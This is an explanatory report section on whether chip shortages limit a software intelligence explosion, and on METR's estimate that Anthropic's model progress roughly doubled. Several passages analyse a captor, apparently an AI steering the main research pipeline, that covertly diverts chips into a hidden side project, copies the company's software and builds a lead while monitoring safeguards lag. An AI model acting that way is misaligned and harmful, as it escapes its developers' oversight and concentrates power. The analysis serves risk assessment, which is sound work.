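The worked examples of a software intelligence explosion assumed that extra research labour can partly make up for a shortage of chips. If it can't, a company with limitless automated researchers would speed up only until it had no chips left to test their ideas, however high the returns to research were. Tom Davidson of Forethought, who takes the possibility of an explosion seriously, considers this compute bottleneck the best objection to it.

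### Why researchers wait for chips

Nobody can reliably work out on paper whether a change to a large neural network will help, so researchers have to train models to find out. If the change only makes a difference at large scale, the models have to be large. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research and development computing power on experiments and 10% on the final training of its models. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* claims that AI companies are short of computing power for experiments, not of researchers.

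A company might have 1,000 researchers and enough chips for 1,000 sizeable experiments a week. If it added a million automated researchers, they could read every past result, write excellent code and argue about which ideas to test, but the company could still run only 1,000 experiments a week. If everyone took turns, each researcher would get one experiment about every nineteen years. They would pick their experiments much more carefully than people do now, and most of the disagreement is about how much that care would help.

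The new agents also need chips to run on, so when the supply is fixed, running more agents leaves fewer chips for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues note OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research compute going to its internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

### The highest possible speed

Economists use a constant-elasticity production function to describe how well one input can replace another. Applied to AI research, it combines research labour *L* and experimental compute *C* into research input *R*:

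$$R = \left[\alpha L^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)\,C^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

As before, α is the weight of labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour can replace compute, and ρ expresses the same thing in a form that suits the formula. If ρ is above 0 (σ above 1), enough labour can replace the chips entirely. If ρ is 0, the formula becomes the one in Forethought's law of motion, where extra labour always helps but by less and less. If ρ is below 0 (σ below 1), the inputs are complements and the scarcer one limits output.

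Measured in units of what the company has today, *L*, *C* and *R* all equal 1. The limit is the value *R* approaches as *L* grows and *C* stays at 1. For any negative ρ, the term containing *L* shrinks towards zero. When ρ is −1, for example, it is proportional to 1/*L*. *R* therefore approaches (1 − α) to the power of 1/ρ. With equal weights, that is 2 to the power of −1/ρ, so a ρ of −0.2 gives 2⁵, or 32.

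| ρ | σ | Greatest possible research input, with unlimited labour | Research input with 900 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | no limit | 30 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 | 17 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 | 10 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5.7 | 4.8 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4 | 3.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.0 |

The last column uses the 900-fold increase in labour from Forethought's definition of full automation. At −0.5 or below, that increase gets the company nearly everything that unlimited labour could.

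Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Davidson, treats *R* as the pace of software progress itself. A ceiling of 32 means that software could never improve more than 32 times as fast as today on the same chips, however many AI researchers there were and however intelligent they became. Forethought's law of motion raises *R* to the power of 0.6 to allow for duplicated work, which lowers the ceiling from 32 to 8, the median jump in Forethought's main forecast. Under this stricter reading, if ρ were −0.2, that jump would take unlimited labour, and 900 times the labour would make progress only four times as fast.

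A company that reached its ceiling would then slow down, because ideas keep getting harder to find while research input no longer grows. With the median values from Forethought's forecast, each doubling of software would take about 19% longer than the last.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what unlimited acceleration would require for different values of σ. If σ is above 1, λ only has to exceed β, so the condition doesn't depend on the supply of chips. If σ is exactly 1, λα has to exceed β, as in the previous section. If σ is below 1, β has to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, since human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI. A temporary acceleration is still possible when σ is below 1, and it could be large if ρ is close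 to zero.

### How much weight the chips carry

Even without a ceiling, the result depends on α. Forethought gives labour and chips equal weight. Economists often estimate such weights from spending, since a company that spends sensibly will spend more on the inputs that contribute more. Using a report in The Information, Whitfill estimates that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, which gives labour a weight of about 0.41.

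If compute's true share is nearer two thirds, labour's weight is one third, and the returns that matter for the feedback loop are a third of those estimated from researchers alone. The medians for computer vision and reinforcement learning fall from 1.44 and 1.58 to about 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues count chips as well as people when they measure research effort, and get returns of about 1 before this reduction and about a third after it, which is well below the threshold.

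These figures leave out the benefit of AI researchers becoming more intelligent, which Forethought's estimate of *r* includes. But *r* is proportional to labour's weight, so changing that weight from a half to a third would lower the median from 1.2 to about 0.8. At that value, progress would jump when the company automated its research and then slow from the first month.

### Evidence from factories

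Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that researchers and experiments are complements. Of the software fields Epoch has studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, each around three to four times a year. Epoch takes this as a sign that experiments matter, but concedes that it can't show how far labour could replace them. Epoch also points out that software libraries and laboratory equipment have already automated a lot of research work without causing an explosion in any field.

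Epoch takes its estimate from American manufacturing, where one study put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. Epoch says that an elasticity this low would stop a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson wasn't sure how Epoch got from one figure to the other, but the formula also gives a low limit. An elasticity of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, and so to a maximum speed of about six times today's. Epoch acknowledges that there is no good estimate for AI research itself and that AI could be an unusual case, but it still thinks people should treat a software-only explosion as unlikely by default.

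Davidson doubts that the factory figure applies to automated AI research. He has heard that estimates of ρ elsewhere in the economy run from −1.2 to −0.15, and they come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two. Automated research would change that ratio by a factor of hundreds or more, and nobody has tested the formula near that range. The estimates also tend to rise when economists allow more time, probably because businesses reorganise around whatever they have plenty of. A factory might need years to reorganise, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could do it in days or weeks.

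Factory estimates also compare more workers with fewer, while an explosion would mostly involve better and faster workers. In a survey Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster a company would progress if all its researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median guess was a factor of six. If they assumed the company's chips stayed the same, raising every researcher to the level of its current best would be enough to reach the ceiling implied by manufacturing.

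In his main argument, Davidson estimates the maximum speed-up and infers ρ from it. He asks AI researchers, and himself, what a company could do with unlimited excellent thinking but only today's chips. It could design better experiments, run them on smaller models, stop the hopeless ones early and make all its code more efficient. Most of these options have no real equivalent in a washing machine factory. The company could also pursue methods that need few large experiments, such as better tools for existing models. A fixed supply of chips would stop progress only if it blocked all of these routes. Davidson finds a maximum speed-up below 10 times implausible and one below 30 times somewhat implausible, so he puts ρ between −0.2 and 0.

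This is a reasonable way to choose ρ without a direct measurement, but ρ then reflects people's guesses about the maximum speed. Someone who thinks extra cleverness would stop helping at five times today's speed would get −0.43 from the same formula. Davidson himself suggests that sceptics could defend a low maximum.

Davidson also says that values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 make little difference until labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude, but the table suggests that the difference matters earlier. With 900 times the labour, research input is 30 times today's if ρ is 0 and only 10 times if it is −0.2. With 100,000 times the labour, the two figures differ by a factor of about 16. Davidson accepts that the value of 0 in Forethought's main model is probably a bit too high. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute rises by five orders of magnitude within a year without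 more hardware.

### Four companies' spending

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity in AI research directly. They looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each of one company in one year. If *w* is the average wage and *q* the price of a unit of computation, a company that keeps its costs as low as possible will follow

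$$\ln\frac{C}{L} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{q} + \text{constant}$$

The slope is σ. The better computation substitutes for staff, the more companies will shift towards it as its relative price falls.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58 (standard error 0.34) when they counted all research compute alike, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. When they instead counted the number of near-frontier experiments the company can run, meaning experiments close in size to its largest training runs, the estimate was −0.10 (standard error 0.18). An elasticity can't be negative in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing without more of these experiments.

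The two versions disagree because a unit of computation got cheaper while a near-frontier experiment got more expensive. In both versions, companies spent a rising share of their budgets on computing. A company that spends a larger share of its budget on something as it gets cheaper is probably using it to replace something else, whereas a company that spends a larger share on something as it gets more expensive probably can't do without it.

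| Observations used | σ, all research compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| All 27, compute price calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as similar in every check, but the last row is an exception, because 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold of 1. With equal weights, it would still imply a ceiling, though one of roughly 300 times today's research input, which is very far from what the second version implies.

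The data are weak too. None of the companies publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. In the second version, this amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. That version's almost perfect fit to the data is weaker evidence than it looks, because they calculated research compute from training compute and then used training compute to help explain it. The ratio of one to three is also hard to reconcile with the estimate that 90% of OpenAI's compute went to experiments, presumably because the two sources define research and training differently.

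Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right. The first has better data, but if it were correct, allowing for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the answer, and it changed it completely. Whitfill and Wu also worked on the 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls the pair's findings inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a more recent model, doesn't address the problem and covers only the question of when AI labour can replace human labour.

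### Do experiments get cheaper too?

In the first version of Whitfill and Wu's model, labour and compute can be complements without causing a bottleneck. Davidson points out that researchers need experiments, and chips are only a means of running them. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability.

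Suppose both inputs do double. The production function has constant returns to scale, so *R* doubles too, whatever the value of ρ. Progress then accelerates if λ is larger than β, with no reduction for the fixed supply of chips. The computer-vision estimate of 1.44 would apply in full, and the elasticity of substitution would hardly matter.

Now suppose useful experiments have to be a fixed fraction of the size of the company's largest training run. An efficiency gain makes the experiments and the largest run more powerful by the same proportion, so the number of useful experiments doesn't change. Better software then gives the company more researchers but no more useful experiments, and the ceiling applies again.

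The truth may lie in between. If each doubling of software cut the compute needed for each experiment by a factor of only 1.4 (the square root of two), experiments would eventually become the scarcer input whenever ρ was negative. Lasting acceleration would then require returns above 2 instead of above 1, before any reduction for chips.

Davidson doubts that near-frontier experiments are essential, because researchers may be able to predict what happens in large models from small ones. He also notes that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past ten years, so the world now has enough chips for fewer near-frontier experiments. If these experiments were the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed. This is a good argument against a strict bottleneck, but the number of researchers also grew enormously, which could have kept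 progress steady despite the shortage of large experiments.

Some evidence suggests that a fixed supply of chips could limit the speed-up. Cunningham and colleagues cite work that found pretraining algorithms improved by a factor of about 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 at frontier scale. If many improvements only help large models, small experiments will miss them. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* similarly warns that software progress may not substantially reduce the computing power that experiments need. If so, estimates based on labour alone overstate the chance of an explosion.

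### Training time is a separate delay

A compute bottleneck limits how fast a company can do research. Training time also delays the benefits of that research, because many discoveries improve the AI researchers only after the company uses them to train a new model. Other discoveries, such as more efficient code for running a finished model, can help almost immediately.

Training could take up a large share of a short explosion. If software doubles every 11 days and a training run lasts 90, software will double eight times during the run. But the company can use efficiency gains to shorten the run instead of improving the model. After four doublings, it could repeat the same training in under six days. Forethought also applies this argument to experiments, since better algorithms have made both training and experiments more efficient in the past.

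Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tentatively concludes that retraining would slow the acceleration somewhat but not stop it. It estimates the delay with a simple theoretical analysis and with a spreadsheet model, which gives the longer delay. The theoretical analysis assumes that companies have already been shortening their training runs as the explosion approaches, so retraining causes less delay. A company that still needed months for each run when it automated its research would accelerate more slowly at first.

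### Experiments that would settle more of it

AI companies could measure the bottleneck by randomly assigning research teams different amounts of labour and compute, then comparing their progress. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials of this kind. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents as the extra labour to save money. They also suggest a still cheaper survey, which would ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice both.

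The survey would help to establish the weights, but it probably couldn't determine ρ. With equal weights, doubling labour alone raises research input by a factor of 1.41 if ρ is 0, 1.40 if it is −0.2 and 1.33 if it is −1, differences too small for any manager to notice. With 100 times the labour, the factors are 10, 6 and 2, which a fairly crude experiment could distinguish. A company could run something close to this experiment today by giving some teams 100 times as many agents as others, with the same chips for experiments. But the agents can't yet replace researchers at everything, so a small gain might only show that people had become the bottleneck.

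A second kind of experiment would test whether small experiments are good enough. Researchers could develop improvements using only small models, then try them all at frontier scale and count how many still worked. If most did, Davidson's case would be much stronger. Only a few companies have enough chips for the frontier-scale tests, which would take chips away from their own training runs.

### What the limit does to a captured pipeline

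An AI that steers the main project directs all the company's research chips, so it gets whatever speed the company gets. The chip bottleneck affects how long it needs to build a given lead. Suppose again that it needs a lead worth three years of ordinary progress, that rivals stay at the ordinary pace, and that software accounts for half of progress. Suppose also that the company has 900 times the labour, loses some of it to duplicated work, and keeps up its initial speed. The AI would then need about 11 months if ρ is 0, two years if ρ is −0.2, and nearly four years at the manufacturing value of −0.4. These calculations ignore the acceleration and the growing difficulty of finding ideas, but they show how much the chips could matter to anyone with a year or two to respond.

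The company would share in all that progress. If its rivals also automated their research and every company reached its ceiling, each company's research input would be proportional to its chips. Someone who had captured a company with half as many chips as its largest rival would then fall further behind over time, and would need outside help to get more chips.

A hidden side project has the same problem on a much smaller scale. The illustrative table below extends the earlier example of a side project with 2% of the chips. It assumes that the AI diverts a fixed share of the company's chips and divides them between agents and experiments in the same proportions as the main project. It also assumes that the side project starts from the same software as the main project and loses labour to duplicated work at the rate in Forethought's model (λ = 0.6).

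| Share of the company's chips | Speed relative to the main project | Speed relative to the whole company before automation, if ρ = 0 | The same, if ρ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 5% | 17% | 1.3 | 0.7 |

A tighter bottleneck slows both projects by the same proportion, so the second column doesn't depend on ρ. The side project can also run very few large experiments. If a near-frontier experiment takes 1% of the company's compute, a side project with 1% can run one at a time, and only if it stops running its agents.

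These speeds describe what the side project can discover by itself. But an insider can also copy the main project's software, so the side project only has to find a private improvement to add to it. If the main project doubles its software every 11 days, a side project with 5% of the chips needs a little over two months to find one private doubling, and one with 1% needs about six months. The main project may well find the same improvement in the meantime, which would end the private advantage.

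Copying software doesn't provide the chips for training. Say the main project trains a new model in a month on half the company's chips. With 5% of the chips, the side project would need ten months for the same run, and with 1% it would need more than four years. A captor with so few chips would have to modify models that the company had already trained.

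## How fast is AI research speeding up now, and what is forecast?

Most of the models discussed so far begin when AI takes over all AI research. That had not happened at any company in 2026, but agents already did enough of the work for the feedback loop to have some effect. In September, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the loop was still too weak to keep progress accelerating by itself. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had a year earlier. Both estimates could easily be true, even though they sound contradictory.

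### Multiplying around the loop

Better algorithms give a company more capable models, which make its research more productive, which leads to better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues describe each link in this loop by its elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when the previous one rises by 1%. The strength of the loop is the product of these elasticities. If the product is above 1, a 1% gain leads to a further gain of more than 1%, and progress keeps accelerating even if the company adds no staff or chips. If it is below 1, each gain is smaller than the last.

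There is also a shorter loop, because the existing algorithms affect how hard it is to find the next ones. Its strength counts towards the total, but after some rearranging the whole condition becomes

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R}\times \varepsilon_{R,C}\times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency, *R* is research effort and *C* is model capability. The first term is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which measures the returns to research. The second is the elasticity of research effort with respect to capability, and the third is the elasticity of capability with respect to efficiency. This test applies while people still do part of the research, whereas Forethought's *r* describes what happens after full automation.

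Cunningham and colleagues set the first term at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. For the third term, they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Comparing models trained with different amounts of compute gives an elasticity of about 6.5, so a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 ECI points.

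For the loop to sustain itself, the second term has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one more point on the index has to make research at least 15% more productive. At that threshold, the 0.065 points raise research effort by 1%, which makes the algorithms another 1% better. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

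Nobody has measured whether it did. Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a February 2025 model that scores 16 points lower. When the older model came out, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. More recently, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold, and the true gain is very likely smaller because the engineers very likely overestimated the benefit.

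A loop of this strength would die away without outside help, but while the company keeps growing, it can more than double what that growth achieves. Suppose hiring and new chips raise research effort by 1%, which eventually makes the algorithms 1% better than they would otherwise have been. At 9% per point, the resulting models raise research effort by about another 0.6%, which leads to a further gain of 0.36%, and so on. The algorithms end up about 2.5% better.

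### How easily the answer changes

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Gain per point needed | Gain per point estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Original calibration | 15% | 9% |
| Algorithms become 10 times as efficient each year, instead of 3 | 7% | 9% |
| Research effort grows 10-fold each year, instead of 3-fold | 32% | 9% |
| AI makes engineers 2 times as productive, instead of 4 | 15% | 4% |
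| The whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 of the 16 points | 15% | 19% |

The second row is enough to reverse the conclusion, and it is a serious possibility because the threefold figure covers only pretraining. For all algorithmic progress, Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of 3.5 and 10 times a year. The third row is more hypothetical, but OpenAI has rapidly increased the computing power it devotes to coding agents, which suggests that research effort has lately grown faster than threefold. Cunningham and colleagues kept the lower figure partly because their estimate of algorithmic progress also dates from before that increase.

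The estimated gain also has problems. In a METR survey, technical workers reported becoming only 1.4 to 2 times as productive. The calculation also combines the fourfold figure from Claude Mythos Preview's system card with the score of a different model, Opus 4.8. Researchers' labour is only one input to research, so a large gain in their productivity yields a smaller gain in research effort.

Cunningham and colleagues think each extra point probably contributes more than the one before, since moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over the 16-point rise can therefore understate the gains near its end. If most of the benefit came late, the loop could already have crossed the threshold by the end of the rise, as the last row of the table shows.

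The 15% threshold also relies on better algorithms and more training compute having the same effect on capability. If many algorithmic gains appear only in very large models, as some evidence suggests, the 6.5 figure may be too high or too low for algorithms. Halving it would double the threshold to about 31%.

Cunningham and colleagues use another method, which doesn't rely on self-reported productivity. They model the effective labour of AI researchers as the computing power running them, multiplied by their capability raised to a power γ. If the company spends its money sensibly, the missing elasticity is γ times the share of the research budget that goes to running AI researchers. Published estimates imply a γ of about 0.15 to 0.3. With a γ of 0.3, the loop would sustain itself once about half the research budget went to running AI researchers, but with a γ of 0.15, even the whole budget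 would barely be enough.

No company publishes that share, although Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low. They ask companies to disclose how they divide their research spending between people, data, experiments and running agents, how quickly their internal algorithmic efficiency is growing, and what proportion of technical advances AI produces. The best evidence on the missing elasticity would be a randomised trial that gave researchers models of different ability and compared how much the researchers achieved. For now, the uncertainty in the calibration is much larger than the gap between 9% and 15%.

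### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR instead looked at how quickly models had improved. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, with access to data on training, compute and unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the work took about two and a half full-time people and fifteen interviews. METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for such work, although companies give it free use of their models.

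The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in the latest year as in the previous two years.

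Overall, METR judges that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, and it considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that some METR staff disagreed about how to interpret the data.

The index may exaggerate the overall speed-up, because AI could be improving faster at well-specified tasks, where a test can easily check the answer, than at choosing a research direction or judging a messy result. The comparison period might also have been unusually slow. Bot Mutiny reports that different ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that this drop might be because Anthropic's older scores were too low, or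 because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The time a captor would need to build a lead depends heavily on these uncertain estimates. In the earlier toy calculation, with rivals at the ordinary pace, a captor improving twice as fast needed three years to build a three-year lead. Under METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times, it would need between ten years and eighteen months. If rivals were improving at 1.4 times the old pace and Anthropic at 1.9, a captor of Anthropic's pipeline would gain only half a year of lead per calendar year and would need six years.

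### What made progress faster

Anthropic was already increasing its training compute before it sped up, and METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from increasing it any faster. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but couldn't account for how long it lasted. METR's best guess is that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though it is very uncertain about this figure too.

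If training compute kept growing at its old rate, the algorithms and data must have improved much more than twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite training compute growing four to five times a year, and their calibration assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year. With compute growth unchanged, algorithmic progress would have to speed up about 3.4 times to double the overall pace, or about 2.7 times using the higher estimate of tenfold algorithmic progress a year. This calculation assumes that the index responds equally to algorithms and compute, and it counts any extra tuning for benchmarks as algorithmic progress.

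A threefold speed-up in software would be a sizeable part of the eightfold jump that Forethought expects from full automation. If the speed-up is real, part of that jump has already happened while people still direct the research, so full automation would add less. Someone who captured the pipeline when it became fully automated would therefore gain a smaller sudden advantage, although the company would reach full automation sooner.

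Employees gave much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, people using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If these estimates are taken literally, the productivity multiplier doubled within four ECI points, which would put the feedback loop over Cunningham and colleagues' threshold. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because employees had put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

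Even if the employees were right, a company's output could easily rise by much less than 12 times. Under Forethought's assumptions about duplicated work and the need for chips, multiplying research labour by 12 would make software progress only about 2.1 times as fast. METR's estimate implies a larger speed-up, of roughly three times. So either extra labour is more useful than Forethought assumes, something besides labour helped, or the benchmark scores overstate the progress.

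Code output is another measure of research speed, but it can mislead. Anthropic reported that its engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. METR researcher Thomas Kwa wrote a note on how this might translate into research speed. Suppose researchers once split their time evenly between coding and other work, and every project needed both in fixed proportion. If coding became instantaneous, they could spend all their time on the other work and finish twice as many projects, which would require only twice as much code.

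An eightfold rise therefore means that either the assumption of fixed proportions is wrong or much of the new code adds less value than the old code did. For example, a company might test many more product ideas because each test takes little work, but find good ones about as often as before. Kwa presents his modelling and conclusions as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with them. OpenAI's figures for agent-workdays also measure activity, so they have a similar weakness as evidence of speed.

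### One step, or a steeper climb?

The blogger thezvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the scores of publicly available models could reflect a single large jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, with no other change in pace. Unreleased models make that explanation less plausible. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, and including these newer results raised the estimated acceleration from 1.7 times, in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, to METR's 1.9.

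This is evidence that the faster pace had lasted, but only weak evidence that it was still increasing. Both figures are averages over a period that began in October 2025, and the later figure's confidence interval easily includes the earlier figure. To show that the pace was still increasing, researchers would need to split the period after October 2025 and find that progress was faster in the later part.

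Cunningham and colleagues describe how AI could produce a temporary growth spurt. If training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, AI might get very good at improving only one of them. Even if that process eventually needs almost no compute, the other still uses half the original total, so overall efficiency can at most double. Some parts of training also have obvious limits. For example, code that already uses half the chip's theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast.

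System cards suggest that AI ability is uneven in this way. Models generally beat human researchers on optimisation problems when the humans are given 8 to 40 hours, but often fail at complicated debugging. Optimisation gets fast feedback because a program can check whether the new code runs faster. Choosing an architecture for a much larger model is harder to check, so progress there may lag behind. A broad range of improvements would help the captor more than one very fast piece of code.

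There are other reasons to expect diminishing returns. AI agents might quickly find the improvements that are easiest for them and then struggle. Some apparent progress in algorithms also comes from better data, and a company can gain only so much from cleaning up the text it already has. But AI could keep producing better exercises for the later stages of training, so research might be able to improve data too.

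METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the following 12 months. It had little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of these bottlenecks, so this part of METR's judgement is especially hard for outsiders to check.

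Money could extend the speed-up even if the software loop remains too weak to sustain it. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for the chips and data used to produce still better models. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at an annualised rate of 8 times in 2026.

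The rise in the companies' combined revenue growth rate is less dramatic than it looks. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so the combined rate would rise as Anthropic became a larger part of the total, even if neither company sped up. Turning revenue into chips also takes longer than copying a better algorithm onto chips the company already has. A captor who needed revenue to buy more chips would have to wait, and would depend on customers and suppliers in the meantime.

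### Anthropic's twofold threshold

Anthropic has committed to having stronger safeguards in place by the time AI research makes two years of progress in one year. According to 80,000 Hours, the company plans by then to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. These measures help protect against capture of the pipeline as well as theft by outsiders, so if Anthropic is late to judge that it has reached the threshold, the pipeline could be exposed for longer.

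In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's reasoning about automated research, finding that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought an internal survey on model use provided little evidence because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. Earlier METR research had also found that people are poor at answering such questions accurately.

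METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a substantial speed-up before full automation. By November this objection looked good, because METR estimated that the pace of progress had doubled even though Anthropic's researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant.

In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic updated its threshold for automated research and told the public that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered the estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but said the overall speedup could plausibly have exceeded 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97.

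KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold.

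The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported an acceleration of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi, which leaves open whether the pace has doubled. After reading METR's November findings and Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. In his statement, carried by ETV Bharat, he promised a further report on where Anthropic stood against its policy.

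The confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the data cannot settle whether the true speed-up is slightly below or above 2. A speed-up of 1.97 gives someone who captures the pipeline practically the same opportunity as one of 2. Anthropic could wait for better evidence, but that evidence would come from newer models, which are the ones it most needs to protect.

### The date and the speed are separate forecasts

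Some of the most prominent forecasts concern when AI will be able to do research without people. In May 2026, Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor autonomously would exist by the end of 2028. His forecast would come true even if the AI took as long as people would to build the successor, or if its developer never allowed it to try.

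By March 2028, OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher that can advance both deep learning and alignment. This is a company target with no stated probability. Thezvi, writing after METR's assessment, thinks that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and that progress is several months ahead of the timeline in AI 2027. He acknowledges that the estimates may be wrong, bottlenecks may appear, and companies may choose to stop.

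Governments or local opposition might also slow progress. Cunningham and colleagues note that local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Forecasters who rely on technical trends have to assume something about how often this will happen. Even after research was fully automated, a delay in building data centres could be a problem for a captor, because the supply of chips would stay fixed for longer.

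METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked whether the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of predicting events, gave it 8%. Neither group had to assume that AI would fully automate research first, and faster growth in chip supply could contribute to the tripling.

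If Anthropic's doubled benchmark progress reflected a doubled growth rate of effective compute, the company would need to speed up by only another factor of 1.5 to reach the level in METR's question. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. Forecasts made before the assessment may therefore be too low, although one company's benchmarks are limited evidence about AI progress as a whole.

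Forethought forecasts a 57% chance that full automation would lead to more than three years' progress within a year, and an 18% chance of more than ten years' progress in that time. If Clark's 60% chance of automation by the end of 2028 applied to the same kind of automation, multiplying the probabilities would give about a 34% chance that full automation arrives by then and leads to more than three years' progress within a year, and about an 11% chance that it arrives by then and leads to more than ten.

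The combined figures are only illustrative. Clark's autonomous system could be much slower and more expensive to run than the AI researchers Forethought has in mind, and might barely speed up research. Progress that makes an early date more likely could also use up some of the easiest improvements, leaving less room for a sudden jump. Or it could show that AI research is easier to accelerate than people thought, which would make both an early date and a high speed more likely.

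How much power a captor gains depends mainly on how fast AI advances once AI research is fully automated. If full automation arrived in 2033 instead of 2028, people would have five more years to prepare, but the captor could still pull ahead just as quickly afterward.

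## How does faster research become an advantage over everyone else?

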